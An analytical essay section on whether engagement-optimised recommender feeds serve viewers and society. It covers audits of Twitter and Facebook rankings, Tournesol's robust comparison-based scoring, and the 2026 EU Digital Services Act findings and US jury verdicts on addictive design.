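Suppose a viewer would need to be paid at least $50 to give up an app for a month on her own, because leaving would shut her out of her friends' conversations. By the usual economic measure, the app is worth $50 a month to her. Yet she would pay up to $20 a month for everyone, including herself, to lose access to it. She and her friends would be better off if they all left, but each would be worse off leaving alone.

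An ordinary A/B test can't detect such a trap, because everybody else still has the app, whichever group a person is in. Researchers would have to ask people to value both that situation and one where nobody has the app, or assign whole schools or groups of friends to go without it. The problem is probably greater for videos that people share and discuss than for a lesson someone watches alone.

The interests of viewers and platforms can also coincide. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than the comparison group's. In the subtitle of their account, *Notifications: Why less is more*, Facebook's analysts claim that both satisfaction and use increased.

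A two-week experiment would have shown only the drop in time spent. Constant prompting doesn't easily explain the later rise, since these users received fewer prompts than the others. They may have come to trust that a notification was worth opening. However, this is a company's report of its own success, and longer use doesn't by itself show that people benefited. Filtering notifications also changes only how often the platform interrupts people. A platform might bring people back with fewer interruptions and still show them a feed they regret watching.

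### Twitter's ranking against what users said they wanted

Comparing what people do with what they say they want gives a more direct test of whether a ranking serves them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed.

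They mixed the two sets in random order and didn't tell participants which feed each tweet came from. For every tweet, they asked which emotions it expressed, how it made the reader feel and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it, among other questions. For political tweets, they also asked how the tweet affected the reader's view of each political side.

The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations. A positive number means the outcome was higher with Twitter's ranking.

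| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
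| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People wanted Twitter's selection only slightly more than the most recent tweets, and wanted its selection of political tweets less. Yet the ranking greatly increased how much people used Twitter. Cunningham and colleagues report that people whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. A company relying on such figures would conclude that its users strongly preferred the ranking, including its choice of political tweets.

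The audit measured people's reactions at one moment, so it can't show whether Twitter's ranking changed their political attitudes. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no significant effect on hostility between political sides over up to three months. The participants in the Twitter audit were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past.

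A chronological feed isn't a reliable baseline either. In the 2020 experiments, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the usual ranking had included measures of quality. Comparing a ranking with a chronological feed therefore doesn't show how close it comes to the best feed a platform could offer.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what people said they wanted. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then took the ten highest, breaking ties at random. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's ranking.

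The new selection was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much as before towards the other. Its effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking. Such a feed might make people more comfortable but leave them with a worse understanding of those they disagree with.

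When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the selection no longer favoured the reader's own side. The drawback may therefore be avoidable, but this version relies on the researchers' judgement as well as the users'. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. Nobody used either version of the new feed, so the audit can't show whether people would have visited less or been glad of the change after a month.

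*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later audit of the same platform (now called X), found that the feed amplifies engaging content that conflicts with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It proposes that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that the system learns from these replies to show them more such posts. The data are consistent with this explanation, but the audit didn't test it experimentally. If it is right, replies could rise and satisfaction could fall month by month in a longer trial of an engagement ranking.

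Northwestern University (2026) describes a longer study, which compared an engagement ranking, a chronological feed and a feed the researchers designed. Their feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and extremely frequent posters, and more to posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. Over two months, they analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly about the quality of discussion, their hostility towards political opponents and their experience of the platform. The new feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Repeated surveys can show whether people tire of a calmer feed after the first week, which the Twitter audit could not detect. But a feed that people enjoy just as much doesn't necessarily make them better off, and two months may be too short to find out.

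## Counting effects on other people, and deciding who judges

A platform could measure perfectly whether a video left its viewer better off and still miss its effects on other people. Suppose a mother watches a video that falsely claims the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles. She is relieved to have a reason to skip her son's injection, gives the video five stars and is still glad she watched it a month later. The following winter, her son catches measles and passes it to a neighbour's baby, who is too young for the vaccine.

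Harm of this kind can outweigh all the viewers' pleasure yet hardly appear in the platform's data. As an illustration, suppose 100,000 parents watch the video and each gains one unit of value from feeling reassured. The vaccinations they skip lead to 20 infections in other families, each doing 10,000 units of harm. The viewers gain 100,000 units and other people lose 200,000, although only one view in 5,000 leads to an infection.

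An ordinary A/B test wouldn't detect the loss, because the babies who fall ill may live with people in either group, or with people who never use the platform. To detect it, the platform would have to vary the video rankings by town and compare the towns' measles records. It would need many towns because outbreaks are rare.

A video can also benefit people other than the viewer. A landlord may give two stars to a dull video about carbon monoxide alarms but still fit an alarm that saves his tenants' lives.

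Wider social effects are harder to establish than infections. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers behind the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, calls social media's role in increasing polarisation "potentially overstated". He doesn't rule out an effect in earlier years. The evidence for demoting divisive videos for the sake of society is therefore weaker than the evidence for demoting false claims about vaccines.

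A robustly beneficial recommender, in Hoang's sense, must account for these effects, for disagreement about values, and for attempts at manipulation. We can use evidence to check whether the claim about the vaccine is false, but not to decide whether a film praising hunting is good for society. And anyone who sells an alternative to the vaccine has a reason to manipulate the platform's judgement.

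Hoang treats disagreement as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Arrow's theorem, one of the theory's best-known results, states that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, another well-known result, states that any fixed rule for choosing among three or more possible winners will sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences, unless one person decides everything. Hoang concludes that designers should aim for a method good enough to avoid outcomes such as severe misinformation, rather than a perfect one.

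### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook tried to include effects on society by asking users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", whose results Facebook's engineers and data scientists posted internally in November 2020. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad.

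That finding alarmed some employees because it suggested that Facebook was spreading the worst posts furthest. A milder explanation is that widely seen posts reach more people who disagree with them, and these people may call a post bad for the world just because they disagree with it.

The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and demoted those posts in the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. According to the internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce their visits or the time they spent. Facebook approved the second version.

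Companies seldom reveal what they do when a better feed reduces visits. In this case, Facebook chose the version that did not. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but according to the summary, Facebook tried another approach because sessions fell.

The experiments don't show that the first version would have made the world better. Facebook measured how many posts its model predicted people would object to, and people can be wrong about what is good for the world. The mother who liked the vaccine video might call it good for the world and a government health campaign bad. The fall in visits also wasn't necessarily a loss to users, since some may have spent the time on something better.

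Posts known as "hate bait" break no rule but attract a flood of hateful comments. Facebook demoted them in groups but not on pages, which publishers use. Two people told Roose and colleagues that the company's policy team had worried about the effect on right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed this and said that attackers could have reduced a page's reach by filling it with toxic comments. That risk is real whatever Facebook's motive was, and it applies to any rule that penalises posts for other people's behaviour.

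### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

Hoang and colleagues founded Tournesol, a public platform where volunteers judge YouTube videos, partly to deal with such attacks. According to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, the platform aims to build a large database of judgements that could steer YouTube's recommendations towards criteria such as scientific accuracy and entertainment value. A contributor compares two videos on each criterion, so she can rate one as more accurate and the other as more entertaining.

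*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) discusses why comparing videos may be better than rating them. Good videos tend to score near the top of a rating scale, so ratings often can't separate the best from the merely good. It is easy to rate a climate scientist's talk as reliable, but harder, and more informative, to say which of two good explanations of climate change a platform should recommend more often. However, a contributor has to keep two videos in mind to compare them, so she will make fewer judgements.

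Tournesol first converts each contributor's comparisons into her own set of scores. In the simplest version, called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that she prefers video A to video B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)),

where θ_A and θ_B are her scores for the two videos. If A scores one point more than B, she should choose A about 73% of the time. The computer looks for the scores that best explain all her choices, with a mild pull towards zero so that a single comparison can't produce an enormous score.

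Contributors may also indicate how strongly they prefer one video. In the generalised model that Fageot and colleagues use, the probability of an answer *r* is proportional to

f(r) · e^(r(θ_A − θ_B)),

where *f* describes how often she would give each answer if the videos were equally good. Suppose, for illustration, that the possible answers are −1 for B, 0 for a tie and 1 for A, and that all three are equally likely for equal videos. If A scores one point more, their probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%.

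Fageot and colleagues also add ordinary ratings to this model by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary video of neutral quality. In simulations without real viewers, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone for the same total effort, provided that the order of the best videos mattered most and the system chose which of them to compare.

The next step is to put different people's scores on one scale, because a score of 5 from one person needn't mean the same as a 5 from another. Suppose Anna gives videos P, Q and R scores of 1, 2 and 3, while Ben gives P and Q scores of 10 and 30 and hasn't seen R. The gap between P and Q is 1 for Anna and 20 for Ben. Multiplying Anna's scores by 20 and subtracting 10 turns them into 10, 30 and 50, so her opinion of R is worth 50 on Ben's scale. (These scores, and those in the next example, are illustrative.)

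This assumes that Anna and Ben agree on how much better Q is than P. They may not, so Tournesol draws on many videos and contributors. It uses an adapted version of Mehestan, an algorithm from *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022). "Sparse" means that each person judges only a tiny share of the videos. Without scaling, someone who compared only excellent videos would give the worst of them a low score, and the platform could treat it as a bad video.

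### Limiting one person's influence

Finally, Tournesol combines the scaled scores. Suppose seven contributors give a video scores of 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50, and an eighth, who wants it ranked low, gives it −1,000. The mean falls from 30 to about −99, while the median falls only from 30 to 27.5.

A median gives no protection, though, to a video that only one person has judged. One solution is to pull the median towards zero. The combined score is then the value *z* that minimises

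z² / (2L) + Σ |z − xᵢ|,

where the xᵢ are the contributors' scores and *L* sets the limit on each person's influence. Each contributor pulls *z* towards her own score with the same force however far away it is, and the first term pulls *z* back towards zero. One extra person can therefore never move the result by more than *L*. The last column uses *L* = 10.

| Who has judged the video | Mean | Median | Median with a limit |
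|---|---|---|---|
| The seven contributors | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| All eight | −99 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Only the eighth | −1,000 | −1,000 | −10 |

The limit also keeps good videos' scores low at first. If three people each give a new video 50, its combined score is only 30, and it doesn't reach 50 until five people have given it that score.

A limit per person doesn't work if one person can open many accounts. According to *Tournesol* (2021), the platform's founding paper, contributors therefore verify an email address from a trusted domain, such as an institution that gives each person only one address. The current system also extends trust from verified contributors to others. The founding paper describes the model as resilient to a minority of contributors who behave arbitrarily, so a large enough group of determined people could still control the result.

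Protecting minorities makes the system easier to manipulate. If it scored each video by the tenth percentile of people's scores, as Hoang's roadmap would allow, attackers who made up just over a tenth of the contributors could give any video a low score. With the median, they would need to make up about half.

Contributors may also exaggerate their scores. With a simple median, someone whose honest score is already above the median gains nothing by raising it. But her answers also affect how the system scales her scores and other people's, which may give her other ways to gain influence. *Robust Sparse Voting* leaves open whether contributors could benefit from this.

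### Few volunteers and disputed criteria

Tournesol remains small. The Firefox add-on directory listed 1,707 users of its browser extension in May 2026, when the developers had just updated it. ExtScope, which tracks extensions, also lists a Chrome version, so the total is higher. The extension adds Tournesol's recommendations to the YouTube homepage even for people without an account, so many of its users may never have compared two videos. Other people may contribute through the website without installing the extension. Even ten thousand volunteers could judge only a tiny fraction of YouTube's billions of videos, and the developers are still appealing for "a very large panel of citizens".

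The contributors are also unlikely to resemble YouTube's viewers. People who volunteer to compare videos for a research project on the ethics of algorithms probably care more than most about science and public affairs. Robust statistics don't correct for this bias. If 90% of contributors prefer lectures to comedy, the median contributor does too, and the system will treat comedy fans as outliers.

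The criteria are also open to dispute. Few people object to accuracy, but they may disagree about how much weight to give it relative to entertainment. Suppose a lecture scores 80 for accuracy and 20 for entertainment, and a comedy sketch scores 30 and 90. The lecture ranks higher only if accuracy gets more than about 58% of the weight. Asking contributors for more comparisons on each criterion won't settle what that weight should be. The platform could ask them directly which video it should recommend more often, but their answers would then reflect their overall values as well as their knowledge of the videos.

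Despite these problems, anyone can inspect what Tournesol does. Contributors can choose to make their comparisons public, and the platform publishes those in a downloadable database, whereas Facebook's users couldn't check how its model had learned what was bad for the world.

### Retention in a simulated society

Some would avoid these judgements and assume that people keep using a service that is good for them and their society. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) tested a version of that assumption in a simulation. The users form a network, and each either cooperates with neighbours or cheats them. Two cooperators gain 1 each, and two cheats gain nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. When a user wants to replace a neighbour who cheats, the recommender suggests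 someone new.

Carvalho measured engagement by how often users replaced their neighbours, and the good of society by the share of users who cooperated. Engagement was highest when the recommender always suggested cheats, because users kept needing new neighbours, and lowest when it always suggested cooperators, because satisfied users stopped asking for replacements. Recommenders that learned to maximise engagement generally left society worse off than those that learned to maximise cooperation, though not always. Letting recommenders compete generally produced better results than using engagement maximisers or making no recommendations.

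The simulation shows how a service can stay busy by failing to solve the problem that brings people to it. The same thing happens with the man with the sore back, who keeps returning for new stretches because none of them works. We can't infer from the simulation how often this happens on a video platform, and a request for a new neighbour is a loose stand-in for retention.

### European findings and American verdicts in 2026

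In 2026, regulators began to challenge engagement-driven feeds directly. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, reached preliminary findings against TikTok in February, Meta in July and TikTok again in November.

The February finding, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* lists the changes the Commission wanted, and The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs* does the same for Facebook and Instagram. The November finding concerns "rabbit holes", in which, according to the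 Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, TikTok recommends more of one type of video the more someone interacts with it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

| Finding | What the company had not assessed properly | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Harm from addictive features | Disable features such as infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
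| Facebook and Instagram, July | Harm from similar features, including heavy use of Reels and Stories | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations less focused on engagement |
| TikTok, November | How its recommender may lead people into rabbit holes | Redesign the "For You" feed |

These findings don't yet oblige the companies to do anything. Each company can examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta could exceed $12 billion, according to *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026). Meta replied that the findings overlook its accounts for teenagers, which let parents limit use to 15 minutes a day. TikTok rejected both findings against it, and a spokesperson said the company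 gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

The Commission faulted both companies for ignoring how long minors use their apps at night. That would make late viewing a warning sign, although a ranking based on watch time treats it as a success. But preventing compulsive use is a lower standard than benefiting the viewer, and a recommender that is "less focused on engagement" still needs another goal. The breaks would also need testing, because sleep reminders on a Chinese platform led people to stay up later.

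Rabbit holes are easier to measure. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research which found that an account set up as a child's could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some including suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. A platform could run such accounts itself and record how quickly one subject takes over the feed. It would also have to find out how often this happens to real people, since a test account may watch sad videos more consistently than a child would.

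The European Commission says TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the "For You" feed. A stranger may enjoy a teenager's dance video, but the teenager bears the risk from the attention it attracts.

In the United States, the pressure came from the courts. Duffy reports that two juries ruled in 2026 that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users, in cases about many of the features the Commission criticised. A jury can decide that a company caused harm and should pay for it, but its verdict doesn't give engineers a new objective or metric. Companies may still change their decisions, because a feature that increases viewing could now expose them to further damages.

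European politicians have also considered keeping children off these services. IBTimes UK's *Brussels Moves to Force Meta and TikTok to Redesign 'Addictive' Apps* reports that an expert panel recommended delaying access until 13 and that at least ten EU countries had announced plans of their own. Age limits would protect some children, but they would leave the feed unchanged for everyone else. Estonia's government objects that children will find ways around the limits.

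Dittmer wants binding design standards and would make companies prove that they comply. She argues that enforcement is slow because the law relies on the platforms' own risk reports and doesn't set a clear enough standard for judging them. Her proposal for feeds based on people's stated preferences would give viewers more say, but it wouldn't protect anyone else, because the mother could ask for more videos against vaccines.

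### Who should decide

A viewer has the best claim to decide what is good for her when a video mainly affects her. The objection that overruling her is paternalistic is strong in that case, but much weaker when other people bear the harm, because she can't accept a risk on behalf of someone else, such as a baby.

Only the company can apply a judgement to billions of videos, and it can act quickly. Days after the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's scores for the quality of news publishers. CNN and National Public Radio became more prominent in the feed, and highly partisan pages became less prominent. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Rosen said that the company had always meant it to be temporary. A few executives had changed the news that a huge number of people saw, using scores that outsiders couldn't examine. The company also loses money if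 a better ranking reduces visits, which is a good reason for someone else to set the standard.

Experts should judge whether a medical claim is true, and publish their reasons so that others can challenge them. Their training doesn't equip them to weigh a small risk to strangers against a viewer's freedom to hear an unpopular opinion. A panel of citizens chosen at random and paid for their time would be better at that than experts or volunteers. If 1,000 people each made 100 comparisons after hearing from experts, they would produce 100,000 judgements. These could be used to train and test a model, as Facebook's survey answers were, but without relying on whoever chose to take part. A random panel could still make bad decisions, and a majority could be indifferent to harm that falls on a few people.

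The law can give such a panel more influence. A company that accepts fewer visits for the sake of other people may lose viewers to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a legal duty applies to both. But a government that decided which lawful videos deserved promotion could favour its supporters over its critics. It would be safer for the law to require platforms to measure specified harms, open the results to independent researchers and publicly explain any decision to override the panel.

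Someone would also have to write the panel's questions, and the wording could change the result. People asked whether a video is bad for the world may condemn an accurate report because it helps the other political side. If they are asked whether the video would lead someone to endanger another person, it is harder for them to favour their own side, but they may overlook slower harms such as a loss of trust in doctors. The panel should see several wordings and be able to propose its own.
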